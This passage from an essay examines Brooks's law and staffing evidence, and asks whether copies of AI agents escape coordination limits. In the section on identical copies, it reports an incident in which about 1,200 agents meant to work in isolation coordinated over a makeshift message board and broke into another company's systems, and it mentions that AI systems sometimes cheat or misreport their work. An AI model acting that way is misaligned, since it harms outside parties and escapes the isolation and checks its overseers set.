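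McConnell cites a British survey in which about half of the managers of "runaway" projects, those more than 30 percent over schedule or budget, tried adding people. Glass (1998), in *Short-Term and Long-Term Remedies for Runaway Projects*, reads the figure from the survey's graphs as 53 percent, compared with 85 percent who extended the schedule. These figures do not show whether adding people worked, and the managers who did so may have had the worst projects.

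### Who has to talk to whom

Another reply is that n(n − 1)/2 counts the pairs that could talk, which may be many more than the pairs that need to. *Brooks's Law*, an entry in a glossary of hacker slang, states that the benefit of dividing work grows with n while the effort of coordinating and merging it grows with n². Brooks was more careful and wrote that the effort grows this way "if" each part needs coordinating with every other part.

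Suppose each worker on the 1,000-hour job has to spend an hour with each of only four others, whatever the size of the team. A hundred workers finish in 63.5 hours instead of 158.5, a speedup of 15.7. Coordination lowers the limit on the speedup slightly, from 20 to 18.5, but an extra worker never makes the job slower.

The effect of adding people depends heavily on how interconnected the work is. Brooks reports figures from Joel Aron, a manager at IBM, for nine large systems. Programmers wrote about 10,000 instructions a year each where there were very few interactions among people and parts, 5,000 where there were some, and 1,500 where there were many. The difference is nearly sevenfold, though systems with many interactions may also be harder for one person to write. Brooks saw the same difficulty in data from Bell Telephone Laboratories. Teams of 83 and 60 programmers produced around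 600 words of program per person per year, while teams of 9 and 13 produced more than 2,200. The large teams were writing the more complicated programs, and Brooks admitted that he could not tell cause from effect.

### The surgical team

Brooks wanted few people to design a system and many to help build it. A small group of excellent programmers would produce a coherent design but take too long. He calculated that OS/360 would still have taken ten years with a team of ten people who were each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer and gained another factor of seven by communicating less.

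Brooks's remedy came from Harlan Mills, also at IBM, who proposed organising programmers like a surgical team. The chief programmer, or surgeon, designs the program, writes and tests the code, and documents it. A copilot knows all the code and argues about the design, but the surgeon decides. The other eight members support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language. Because the surgeon and copilot don't divide the problem, they avoid the negotiation that two programmers who split a job as equals need whenever their parts compete, for instance for memory.

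Brooks claimed that 200 people could then work on a system while only the 20 surgeons needed coordinating. Two hundred people form 19,900 pairs, while 20 surgeons form 190. Even if everyone within each team of ten also talks to everyone else on that team, that adds only 900 pairs, bringing the total to about 5 percent of the 19,900. Brooks's evidence was thin, consisting of one small-scale trial with what he called "phenomenally good results". He added that a large system would still need a single architect above the surgeons. Researchers have since tried a similar arrangement with AI agents.

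Leaders can become bottlenecks, though. Suppose the hundred workers on the 1,000-hour job stop meeting each other and instead each spends an hour with one leader. The leader needs a hundred hours for these meetings, so waiting for the leader replaces the coherency delay, and the job ends hardly any sooner than when everyone met everyone. The workers do have far more time free for other jobs.

A hierarchy shortens the queue. Ten leaders can each meet ten workers in the same ten hours, and a chief can then spend an hour with each leader, which makes 20 hours of meetings. If the meetings come before the divided work, the job takes about 80 hours. Each further level lets the team grow tenfold and adds only ten hours, as long as an hour is enough to pass on what a whole branch needs to know, but often it isn't. Brooks thought a tree described authority well but was a "barely passable approximation"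 to the way people communicate, which is why organisations with tidy charts also have committees and task forces.

Clean interfaces reduce how much programmers need to communicate. An interface is the agreed boundary between two parts of a system. If one programmer writes the part of a payroll program that calculates tax, the others need to know only what to give it, such as a salary and a tax code, and what they will get back. The programmer can rewrite the code inside that part without telling anyone.

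David Parnas, a computer scientist, argued that programmers work best when they cannot see inside each other's parts of a program. On OS/360, by contrast, every programmer received a copy of all the project's documents, which stood about five feet thick within six months, and had to file some 150 changed pages a day. In 1975 Brooks called Parnas's approach a recipe for disaster because it relies on interfaces that are complete and precise, but twenty years later he wrote that Parnas had been right and he had been wrong.

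His earlier worry is still partly justified. In one of his examples, a programmer makes a function slower because statistics show that application programs rarely use it, while a colleague is designing a major part of the system that depends on that function being fast. Neither would learn of the conflict from an interface that lists only the function's inputs and outputs.

Interfaces also take time to design, and much of that work has to happen before anyone can divide the rest. Suppose that on the 1,000-hour job, 20 more hours of serial work on the interfaces cut the time each pair spends together from an hour to 15 minutes. A team of ten would finish 13 hours later, but a team of 62 would finish 26 hours earlier, in about 101 hours. No team of any size could finish that quickly with the old interfaces.

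## The case that copies of an AI escape both limits

Brooks's newcomers knew nothing about the project and took up their colleagues' time while they learned. People who expect AI to escape Brooks's law reply that this delay comes from the limits of human workers rather than from the work itself. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the technology podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company staffed entirely by AIs that can do almost anything a person can do. Google could copy its best engineers "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact" instead of finding and training a million of them. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well and assign them to a thousand projects at once. Copies of the chief executive would replace 30,000 middle managers, and a central AI would absorb what every copy had learned. The copies would exchange internal representations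 instead of words, so Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He was only 25 percent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider AI systems that match expert AI researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that one leading developer's computers could run enough copies to equal at least millions of top researchers.

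The argument predates today's AI agents. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists copying, cooperation, communication and the transfer of skills. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar list, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Sotala quotes Amdahl's formula and accepts that a huge increase in computing power might make a mind only modestly faster, though the mind could then take on larger problems, as Gustafson argued. On this view, both laws still hold, but AI changes the numbers that go into them.

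| How an AI instance differs from a person | What this changes |
|---|---|
| A copy has the original's skills and can start with its context | Ramp-up |
| Instances can read the same files and logs at once | Communication between pairs |
| Copies can share one goal | Supervision and negotiation |
| The thousandth copy is as able as the first | How much each added worker contributes |
| An instance can run faster than a person | The length of every thinking step, including the serial ones |

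In *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke*, Casado and Nagaraj (2026) argue instead that AI "repeals" Brooks's law because small teams can now spend money on computing power rather than on more engineers. Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. In the firm's internal data, larger AI companies have nearly three times the revenue per employee of other software and technology companies. That is evidence that a company can grow with few people, but not that adding workers speeds up a late project.

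### Newcomers who already know the job

In the earlier ramp-up calculation, adding five people to a team of ten with four weeks left increased the remaining time to 4.7 weeks. If the five had been copies of people already on the team, the fifteen workers would have finished in 2.7 weeks. Copies need no ramp-up, so the break-even point falls to zero and adding them shortens the project however late they join.

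AI companies copy a model's skills exactly whenever they start another instance of it. Knowledge of a particular project is harder to copy. Today's agents keep most of it in their context, the limited amount of text they can take into account at one time. If a model's context can hold 1,000 pages and a project's history fills 700, an instance that starts with the full history has room for only 300 more, and running a hundred instances doesn't give any of them more room. An instance that starts with a short brief has plenty of room but has to look up the rest of the history as it works, which is a kind of ramp-up. Longer contexts would reduce this problem, and so would models that could permanently learn from their work.

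Copying also doesn't remove the delay that mattered most in Brooks's example, the roughly 3 person-months lost to redividing the work and testing it for longer. If the two newcomers had been copies who needed no training, the five workers would have had those 3 person-months of work on top of the 9 remaining, and would have finished 4.4 months after the project began. That is sooner than the five months the original three would have needed, but still past the four-month deadline.

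### Sharing files and passing on summaries

Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases, so that each knows everything any of them learned in the previous hour. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* suggests that AIs could send each other lists of numbers from their internal processing, and includes a guess that better coordination might be worth a factor of 3 to 10.

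Gunther's formula gives an idea of what quicker communication would do. On the 1,000-hour job, each pair had to spend an hour together, and the fastest team had 31 members and was 9 times as fast as one worker. If each pair needs only 36 seconds, a hundredth as long, the fastest team has 308 members and is 17.8 times as fast as one worker. Even if communication took no time, the speedup could not exceed 20, because 50 hours of the job are serial.

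A shared file saves its writer from repeating things, but everyone else still has to read it. If each instance adds a page an hour, every member of a team of a hundred has about a hundred pages to read each hour, and every member of Bostrom's population of a billion would have about a billion. Bostrom avoids this by having the copies transfer memories directly, which he says requires a standard memory format. Copies of one model may well have such a format, but today's teams of agents mostly work through messages and files. Patel also thinks short messages may have an advantage, because having to compress information can turn it into insight.

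Instances that can't read everything depend on summaries, and *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a general reason why summaries can do harm. By the data processing inequality, processing a record cannot add information about the right answer that the record lacked. An agent with the whole record can therefore, in principle, do at least as well as one with only a summary. This remains true however good the models become, but it depends on one agent being able to hold the whole record and make full use of it.

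The loss can also be zero. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) measures it as the information in the full record that is relevant to the next worker's task but missing from the message. In the payroll program, the part that calculates tax needs only a salary and a tax code, so a message with those two items loses nothing relevant. A half-finished investigation is much harder to pass on because nobody yet knows which details will matter.

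*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured this loss in chains of agents that had to work out hidden rules, each leaving a note for the next. Every model tested lost information. When a rule took several agents' turns to work out, the early agents left out clues they could not yet interpret, so later agents could not put them together. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. When agents wrote from the full record instead, with notes still limited to 300 characters, the two strongest models regained 70 and 82 percent of the loss in the settings where it was largest. A designer can therefore prevent much of the loss by giving agents the full record, provided that it is still small enough to read.

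Handing work to a fresh agent can be worthwhile even if something is lost in the handover. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a model in which a single agent may make more errors as its context fills up, while a team gives each agent a fresh context but incurs a "handoff tax" at each handover. Suppose, using invented rates, that a job has 40 steps, all of which must succeed. A single agent that fails on 0.5 percent of its first 20 steps and 2 percent of the next 20 would complete the job 60 percent of the time. Two agents doing 20 steps each would complete it 82 percent of the time if the handover were perfect, and they would still do better than the single agent if the handover ruined fewer than about a quarter of the jobs. Handovers would be less useful for a future AI model that stayed accurate with a full context.

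Agents also may not need to talk to everyone on their team. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) found that the overhead of pairwise communication in AI coding teams is "real but shallow". After an opening round of messages, each agent stays in contact with roughly two to five others, and the growth in messages levels off between 8 and 16 agents. This resembles the earlier case in which each worker met only four others and extra workers never slowed the job. However, it is weak evidence that teams of thousands would behave the same way. Even at the sizes tested, the exponent for communication growth on one task changed from 1.76 to 2.44 between sessions with the same model. An exponent of 2 would mean that communication grows with the square of the team's size.

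### Colleagues who are all alike

Large human organisations put much of their effort into getting people to work towards a common purpose. Sotala cites the economist Mancur Olson's argument that members of a large group tend to leave the work to others, because one person's contribution hardly affects the result. Bostrom expects that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with one goal, would avoid such problems. This is possible in principle, but only if someone gives the copies the right goal. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents cooperated, but not on what OpenAI had asked for. As long as AI systems sometimes cheat or misreport their work, somebody has to check it, which adds to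 the work of coordination.

Copies also do not become less able as their number grows. Economists often assume that n researchers make n^λ times the progress of one, where λ is the parallelization exponent. If λ is below 1, each added researcher contributes less than the one before. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that λ should be closer to 1 for AI than for people. When a field grows quickly, salaries rise and the average newcomer is less able, and both effects look like a penalty for working in parallel.

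Suppose a field doubles its spending and progresses 1.5 times as fast, which gives a λ of 0.58. If higher salaries meant that the money bought only 70 percent more researchers, λ is really 0.76. If the new researchers were also only 80 percent as productive as the existing ones, it is 0.91. These invented figures show how an estimate based on budgets could make adding copies look much less useful than it would be.

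However, copies tend to have the same ideas. Trammell (2026) suggests in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two physicists who thought as differently as Einstein and Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred copies of Einstein. A weaker newcomer who thinks differently may add more than another copy of the best researcher. Copies are also poor at checking each other's work. If two reviewers each miss one error in ten, together they miss one in a hundred if their blind spots are unrelated, but still one in ten if their blind spots are identical.

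Trammell regards the similarity of copies as a severe limitation today but not a permanent one, because developers should eventually be able to train instances to differ from one another more than people do. The quality of the copies raises λ and their similarity lowers it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Forethought uses a λ of 0.6 for AI researchers but says it knows of no good evidence about the value.

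### Faster workers compared with more workers

Bostrom distinguished three ways an intelligence could far exceed a human one, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is especially good at work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. These correspond fairly closely to speed, throughput and depth. Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually build the others, so all three could eventually achieve the same things, though they differ in what they can do directly.

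Under Amdahl's law, making workers faster helps more than adding workers. If a job has a parallel fraction of 0.9, a hundred copies finish it in 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the time one worker needs, a speedup of 9.2. One worker who is ten times as fast gets a speedup of 10, because every step, including the serial ones, takes a tenth of the time. It takes 9 copies to match a worker five times as fast and 81 to match one nine times as fast, and no number of copies can match one ten times as fast. The two gains multiply, so a hundred copies that are each ten times as fast get a speedup of 92.

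Forethought's model of AI research also favors faster thinking over more researchers. In the model, thinking and computing power for experiments each account for half of what drives progress, so thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Thirty times as many researchers have to work in parallel, so λ also applies, and the gain is 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8. Having 900 times as many researchers at human speed would give a factor of 7.7, while 30 times as many who each think 30 times as fast would give 15. The exact gains depend on the guess for λ, but speed helps more than numbers whenever λ is below 1. A heavy penalty for parallel work is therefore a weaker argument against fast AI progress than it seems, if developers can run fewer, faster instances. Forecasters often assume that AI workers will be both more numerous and faster. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for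 AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical company with 200,000 copies that each run 50 times as fast as a person.

In Overcoming Bias' *Em Software Results*, the economist Robin Hanson considered an extreme case of speed, using "ems", or computer emulations of human brains. An engineer running a million times as fast as a person could spend a subjective century writing a large system alone, with nobody to coordinate with, and finish in less than an hour of real time. Hanson expected the engineer to forget code written decades before, and suggested making temporary copies that would find bugs, explain their work to the original and then stop. This resembles Brooks's surgical team, with copies of the surgeon as the assistants. Hanson still saw a use for teams of different minds on projects that need different temperaments.

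*Superintelligence 5* notes that a group's variety can give it an advantage over one fast worker, but argues that a single fast system could also try different approaches one after another. That argument holds only if the system can think in different ways.

For now, making an AI faster is harder than running more copies of it. Bostrom points out that microprocessors switch about ten million times as fast as neurons fire, which in principle leaves a great deal of room for faster thinking. The gain may be smaller than that ratio, since each of an AI's thoughts may take an enormous number of operations. Hanson observed that processor speed had improved much more slowly than processor cost for over a decade, and he expected this to continue. If so, better hardware will tend to provide more copies rather than faster ones.

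Communication also seems slower to faster workers. An instance that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person experiences a one-second wait for a message as about 17 minutes. In an earlier Overcoming Bias post, Hanson quotes the programmer François-René Rideau, who wrote that "Amdahl's Law applies to ems" and predicted that very fast programmers would find agreeing on a change to shared code as laborious as people find agreeing on an industry standard.

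### Steps that thinking cannot shorten

Hanson's engineer finishes within the hour only if the software never has to wait for slower physical systems. Suppose a ten-day job consists of eight days of thinking and two days of waiting for tests. A worker who thinks ten times as fast needs 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 days, a speedup of about 3.6, and one who thinks infinitely fast still needs two days. This is Amdahl's formula with thinking in place of the parallel part and waiting in place of the serial part.

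AI research has waits of this kind. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more. If a research team spent one month planning a model and three months training it, instant planning would only shorten the cycle from four months to three. More computers allow more experiments at once, but Trammell notes that each experiment contains calculations that can't start until earlier ones finish, and that only technical advances such as faster chips would shorten this sequence.

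According to Chan and colleagues, developers could reduce the wait for training by continuing to improve one model after its initial training, or by making training more efficient so that a model reaches a given level sooner. Faster thinkers might also need fewer experiments, because they could plan each one more carefully and learn more from its results. But no amount of thought can make a physical process instantaneous. How often a job has to wait for one depends on the field and its methods, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much such waits would slow AI research.

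## What happened when staff were added to software projects

According to the ramp-up arithmetic, people who join a late project can speed it up or slow it down, depending on how much work is left and how easily the team can divide it. It is hard to find out which usually happens because nobody can run the same project twice, once with the added people and once without.

### Why project records mislead

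Managers add staff to projects that are going badly rather than at random. About half the managers of runaway projects did so in the British survey that McConnell cites. This can make added staff look harmful even when they help. For example, a company might have fifty easy projects that take 10 months each and fifty hard ones that would take 20. If it adds people only to the hard ones, and those then finish in 17 months, the projects with added staff will have taken 7 months longer than the others, even though the extra people saved 3 months on each.

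Beckett (2013), in *Staff That Project!*, recalls joining a project planned for at most 25 people and about 8 months. Beckett was number 60 of the 80 people who eventually worked on it, and it took 18 months. A database would record this as a large, slow team. The extra people may have caused the delay, or the job may have been much bigger than its managers thought and needed more staff and more time. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, projects with large staffs tend to add people in response to any problem, while small teams usually try something else, so a team's size partly reflects how many problems it has had.

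Project records can also make adding staff look more effective than it is. A database of completed projects omits cancelled ones, so if enlarged teams fail more often than small ones, the data includes only the more successful enlarged teams.

### Running the same project again on a computer

Tarek Abdel-Hamid, then at the US Naval Postgraduate School, made up for the missing comparison by simulating projects. He used system dynamics, a method for modelling quantities that feed back on one another. For example, when a project is late, managers hire more people, experienced staff spend time training them, and the project may fall further behind.

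*On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1990) describes a model with more than 100 causal links, based on a field study of project managers in five organisations. In the model, new people are less productive than experienced staff and take up experienced staff's time. Larger teams lose more time to communication, but people also work harder when they think they are behind. Managers hire no more newcomers than they believe their experienced staff can absorb, and they can't see clearly how much work is left until late in the project.

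To check the model, Abdel-Hamid used it to reproduce DE-A, a NASA project to write software for controlling a satellite. NASA had planned for 16,000 instructions, 320 working days and 1,100 person-days. The program grew to 24,400 instructions and took 380 days and 2,200 person-days. Because NASA required the software to be finished 90 days before the launch, the managers hired heavily towards the end. The simulation followed the real project closely, and Abdel-Hamid then ran the simulation again with two other plans.

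| Plan at the start | How the team grew | Days taken | Person-days used | Average team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 days, 1,100 person-days (NASA's) | Steadily, with a rush at the end | 380 | 2,200 | 5.8 |
| 237 days, 3,500 person-days | Large from early on, then stable | 243 | 3,516 | 14.5 |
| 237 days, 1,305 person-days | Small for most of the project, then a late rise | 316 | 2,588 | 8.2 |

The second and third plans had the same deadline. The team that was large from early on finished 73 days sooner than the one that grew late, but used 36 percent more effort. In this model at least, a manager who accepts the extra effort can shorten a project by adding people early.

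Those runs compare whole staffing plans and don't isolate the effect of the last people hired. In *The dynamics of software project staffing*, Abdel-Hamid (1989) had used the model to test how far people and months were interchangeable on one project. He and Stuart Madnick of MIT concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but does not always make it later, a conclusion that Brooks quoted in 1995. The project can cost more without finishing later because a newcomer who contributes slightly more work than they take from colleagues lets it finish sooner, but the company still pays for all their time on the project.

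Hsia, Hsu and Kung (1999), in *Brooks' Law Revisited*, also found in simulations that late additions always raise the cost. Whether they delay the project depended on how many of its tasks had to wait for one another. The earlier ramp-up example shows why. Five people joined a team of ten with ten weeks left, and the project finished in 8.7 weeks, assuming the team could divide all the remaining work. If the last five of the ten weeks are a sequence of tests that extra people cannot shorten, the team can share only 50 person-weeks of work. The enlarged team finishes that work after 5.3 weeks and the tests after 10.3, slightly later than if nobody had joined. The last useful moment to add people moves from six weeks before the end of the project to six weeks before the start of the tests. Hsia and colleagues call a cut-off of this kind T. It differs from project to project, so any general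 rule about how late is too late looks doubtful.

In other simulations, adding staff to a late project had little effect. *Sociology in Software Engineering* (Caulfield, Kohli and Maj, 2004) modelled eight developers on a job of 90 person-months. A new developer worked at 50 percent of capacity for two months and 75 percent for the next four, and each developer had to coordinate with only some of the others. Standard estimates put the job at 12 months, but it took just over 24. The project finished only marginally sooner when the manager decided in month 8 to hire four more people, who arrived around month 10. Trying to double the workforce saved one more month.

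This gain is strangely small. Under the model's productivity figures, adding four people with fourteen months to go should save roughly four months if the original eight are experienced by then and coordination takes no extra time. The model leaves out the hours that experienced people spend teaching, so those hours can't explain the shortfall. Caulfield and colleagues remark that "some constraining force" seems to be at work, but they do not identify it, so their result is weak evidence about real teams.

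The ability of the newcomers matters too. *Reassessing Brooks' law through consideration of manpower abilities* (2011) reports a simulation in which a late project recovers a significant amount of time if the people who join are capable enough. *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) reports that the rates at which people left, joined and learned the job could together raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent.

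A simulation can vary one decision and hold everything else fixed, which a manager can't do on a real project. This makes it a good way to test whether adding staff must delay a project. If simulated newcomers need teaching and talk to their colleagues, and the project still finishes earlier, then Brooks's reasons do not guarantee a delay. A simulation can't show how often real projects are delayed, because its results depend on values the modeller chose. Matching DE-A's history is reassuring but not decisive, because a model with a hundred links could probably match one project in several ways, with each version producing a different result for what would have happened if NASA had stopped hiring.

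### QSM's comparisons of large and small teams

The largest body of field data comes from Quantitative Software Management (QSM), which sells estimation methods and tools for software projects and keeps a database of completed projects. QSM has an interest in persuading managers that guessing about staffing is expensive, though that doesn't make its figures wrong.

In *Adding Manpower to a Late Software Project Makes it Later*, published by Project Times, Kate Armel and Donald Beckett of QSM tried to test Brooks's law directly, using large information technology projects from the previous decade. When they plotted average staff against the amount of new and changed code, a gap opened at about 100,000 lines between most projects and a group with far more people. Up to that size, heavily staffed projects took the average time or less. Above it, even the fastest had schedules only within the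 normal range. Heavily staffed projects had more defects than average at every size, and the excess grew steeply with the size of the program. They cost about three times the average at 50,000 lines and almost eight times at a million.

Armel and Beckett don't report how many projects they compared, and they give two answers to whether adding staff makes a project later: "later" in one place and "hard to tell" in the conclusion. The second answer is better, because they compared projects by average staff over the whole job, so a team that was large from the first day counts the same as one that doubled partway through. Their comparison tests the effect of team size, and only indirectly tests Brooks's law.

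QSM's other studies have the same limit but give more detail. In *History is the Key to Estimation Success*, Armel (2016) split 1,060 projects completed between 2005 and 2011 into two groups at the median team size. The typical small team had 2.1 people and the typical large team had 8.5. Pendergrass (2019), in *4 Key Studies on Team Size*, reports a December 2018 comparison of 390 applications, many of them built with agile methods, in which teams work in short cycles and revise their plans often. An earlier QSM study used 564 projects.

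| Source | Size of program (lines of code) | Teams compared | Schedule of the larger teams | Effort or cost | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armel | 5,000 | 5 or more people against 4 or fewer | 24% shorter | 3 times | Density more than doubled |
| Pendergrass | 10,000 and 20,000 | 9 or more against fewer than 4 | About 30% shorter | Up 350% | Up 500% |
| Armel | 50,000 | 5 or more against 4 or fewer | 6% shorter | 4 times | Density tripled |
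| QSM | 100,000 | More than 20 against fewer than 5 | 2% shorter (8.92 months against 9.12) | | |

The large increase in effort follows almost entirely from the schedules. Effort is people multiplied by time, and Armel's large teams had about four times as many people as the small ones. A team four times the size that finishes 6 percent sooner uses 3.8 times the effort, and one that finishes 24 percent sooner uses 3.0 times. This arithmetic doesn't explain why so many more people saved so little time.

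It is also odd that large teams saved the least time on the biggest programs, which should have more parts to share out. QSM attributes this to rework. More people create more defects, and the rounds of fixing and retesting use up the time gained earlier. That fits the defect figures and Brooks's worry about communication. Selection would produce the same pattern, though, if big teams are assigned to the more difficult of the big programs. In a presentation for QSM, Beckett (2011) noted that the worst performers had large teams and were mostly military projects, but doubted that the nature of military work could fully account for their results.

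Matching projects by lines of code can also make a large team look faster than it was. If two of its members write the same function without knowing of each other's work, the duplicate code counts as extra output. Beckett's 2013 study partly avoided this problem by measuring more than 2,000 projects in function points, which count what a program does for its users. Within each size range, he found no evidence that larger teams took less time, and among the largest projects they took longer.

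Comparing two team sizes can also miss a better size between them. Lawrence Putnam, who developed QSM's estimation model, sorted about 500 business projects, averaging 57,000 lines, into five groups by team size. According to *20.6 Tradeoffs Between Schedule and Effort* (2009), an online copy of a section of McConnell's book on estimation, the schedule shortened as teams grew from about two people to between five and seven. Teams of 9 to 11 took longer than teams of five to seven and used more effort. With 15 to 20 people, the schedule stayed flat and effort rose sharply. If that curve is right, the typical teams of 2.1 and 8.5 people that Armel compared were on either side of the best size, and a team of six might have done better than both. The curve resembles the one from Gunther's formula, but it peaks at a much smaller team than in the invented example of 31 workers. Putnam's projects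 were all medium-sized business systems, so the best team size may differ for other kinds of software.

### The shortest possible schedule

In Communications of the ACM (2019), the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer argued that Brooks's law describes bad management, since a competent manager can use a larger team to improve a project. He proposed replacing it with what he calls the Shortest Possible Schedule theorem, taken from McConnell's book. According to the theorem, a manager can finish a project sooner by spending more on people, but never in less than 75 percent of the nominal schedule, which is the one that standard estimation methods give as the best.

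Meyer gives the example of a project that would take three developers a year. Under his limit, no team, however large, can deliver it in less than nine months. The greatest possible speedup over the three-developer team is therefore 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

The limit is an empirical claim despite the word "theorem". McConnell plotted effort against schedule for several published studies and cost models, and Meyer observes that all the curves allow some shortening but none allows more than 25 percent. The curves differ on how much effort this adds. One widely used model, COCOMO II, estimates a project's effort from the size of the program and from ratings of factors such as the team's experience. Its developers calibrated it on 161 industry projects. Yang, Chen and colleagues write in *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort* that COCOMO II adds 14 percent to the effort when the schedule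 is 15 percent shorter than nominal, and 43 percent when it is 25 percent shorter. Under Putnam's rule of thumb, a 15 percent cut doubles the effort.

Cutting the schedule of Meyer's 36 person-month project by 15 percent means finishing in 10.2 months. The COCOMO II estimate for this schedule is 41 person-months, which requires a team of four, while the estimate from Putnam's rule is 72 person-months, which requires a team of seven. Both estimates imply a higher cost, but they differ too much to be of much help to a manager deciding how many people to hire.

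The figure of 25 percent is also less solid than Meyer suggests. It can't be a precise constant, because the "nominal" schedule it depends on is itself an estimate. Yang and colleagues compared the actual schedules of the 161 projects with COCOMO II's predictions. Managers had described 99 of the projects as running to a normal schedule, and 19 of those 99 took less than 77 percent of the predicted time. Perhaps those 19 teams came close to the limit or passed it without noticing, but more likely, in many cases, the prediction was too long.

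Some of the agreement between curves may come from how the models were designed. The COCOMO II scale ends at 25 percent compression, and Yang and colleagues suggest extending it. *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort in COCOMO II Model* deals with projects that need more compression than the scale allows. Another commercial model, SEER-SEM, treats any schedule shorter than its optimum as impossible, and QSM uses a parametric model, a formula with adjustable constants, to set the limits on how short a project can be. A safer conclusion is that the effort needed to shorten a schedule rises quickly, and that somewhere not far below the usual schedule, further shortening becomes impossible.

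Meyer's rule and Brooks's law can both be true. Meyer accepts that Brooks was writing only about projects that are already late, whereas the shortest possible schedule is mainly a guide to planning. By COCOMO II's figures, Meyer's project could finish in nine months with an average of nearly six people. If the manager starts with three and adds the others in month eleven, the newcomers have one month to learn the job and be useful, and the project may well end later than it would have without them.

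### What evidence would settle the matter

The strongest evidence is that adding people raises cost, as it did in Abdel-Hamid's and Hsia's simulations and in QSM's comparisons. This is expected unless the extra people shorten the work in proportion to their number. QSM's larger teams saved up to about 30 percent of the time on small programs and almost none on large ones. Only QSM's data show harm to quality, but that harm affects the cost and time comparisons too, because a product delivered on the same date with three times the defects is less finished. None of this evidence tests the literal claim that people who join a project late delay its completion. The simulations make it likely that they delay some projects but not others, depending mainly on how much divisible work remains.

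A direct test would randomly assign extra people to some late projects and not to others. Abdel-Hamid used simulation partly because controlled experiments in software engineering are so expensive. This test would be expensive because it would need many projects. If the time needed to finish similar late projects typically varies by 30 percent either side of the average, a trial would need about 140 projects in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10 percent change in that time.

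Unplanned staffing changes would be a cheaper source of evidence. When a company cancels one project and moves its people to another, or a hiring freeze blocks help that was already approved, team size changes for reasons that have little to do with how the project is going. A useful record would include the date each person joined, the work remaining on that date, the hours colleagues spent teaching them, and the defects users found after release. It should also include the time the team spent dividing the work again, because the delay in Brooks's own example depends on it.

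## Whether people in larger groups produce less each

Most of the staffing records above compare small teams with large ones, so they are better evidence of how output per person varies with group size than of Brooks's law. Output per person can fall while the group's total still rises. If ten people write 100 pages a month and twenty write 160, output per person drops from 10 pages to 8, but the total is 60 percent higher. For the total to fall, as it does past the peak of Gunther's curve, output per person has to shrink faster than the group grows.

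### Pulling on a rope

Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, reported in 1913 that the people he tested pulled less hard on a rope in groups than alone. People tend to produce less each as their group grows, which psychologists call the Ringelmann effect. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) describes the decline he found as linear, which can hold only for small groups. If each extra person reduced everyone's pull by 5 percent of their solo strength, ten people would pull as hard as 5.5 separate people, an eleventh would add nothing, and a group of 21 would not pull at all.

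People in a group may pull at different moments, which is a failure of coordination, or try less hard, which psychologists call social loafing. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner treated a group's result as the best its members could achieve together, minus these two losses. The best possible result depends on the task.

In some tasks, such as pulling a rope or stuffing envelopes, the group's output is the sum of what its members do, so ten people who each work as well as they would alone do ten times the work of one. Other tasks need only one person to find the right answer. If each person has an independent 20 percent chance of solving a riddle, a group of ten has an 89 percent chance that somebody solves it, and a group of twenty has a 99 percent chance. Doubling the group almost halves the success per person, even though nobody has slacked off or got in anyone's way. A third kind of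 task fails if any member fails. If each person has an independent 95 percent chance of finishing an essential part on time, a group of ten finishes on time 60 percent of the time and a group of twenty only 36 percent.

Falling output per person is a sign of poor teamwork or low effort only on tasks where people's contributions add up. Software development mixes three types of task. Work on separate features adds up, only one person needs to find the cause of a fault, and a release can fail because one essential part fails. A single number is therefore unlikely to describe how output changes with team size on every project.

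### From ten people to a hundred

Researchers usually assume that total output grows as n^β, where n is the number of people, and then estimate β. If β is 1, output per person is the same at every group size. The parallelization exponent λ in forecasts of AI research is the same kind of exponent.

If a team of ten completes 100 tasks a month and β is 0.8, a team of a hundred completes 10^0.8 = 6.3 times as many, or 631 tasks, and output per person falls from 10 tasks to 6.3. If β is 1.3, the larger team completes 1,995 tasks, or 20 per person. The hundredth person adds about 5 tasks with the lower exponent, which is 0.8 times the average, and about 26 with the higher one. The larger team completes more tasks in both cases, because total output falls as the team grows only if β is negative.

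### Two answers from open-source software

Open-source projects publish their code and, usually, its full history of changes. Developers save their changes in batches called commits, each with an author and a time, so researchers can count both people and work without relying on managers' reports.

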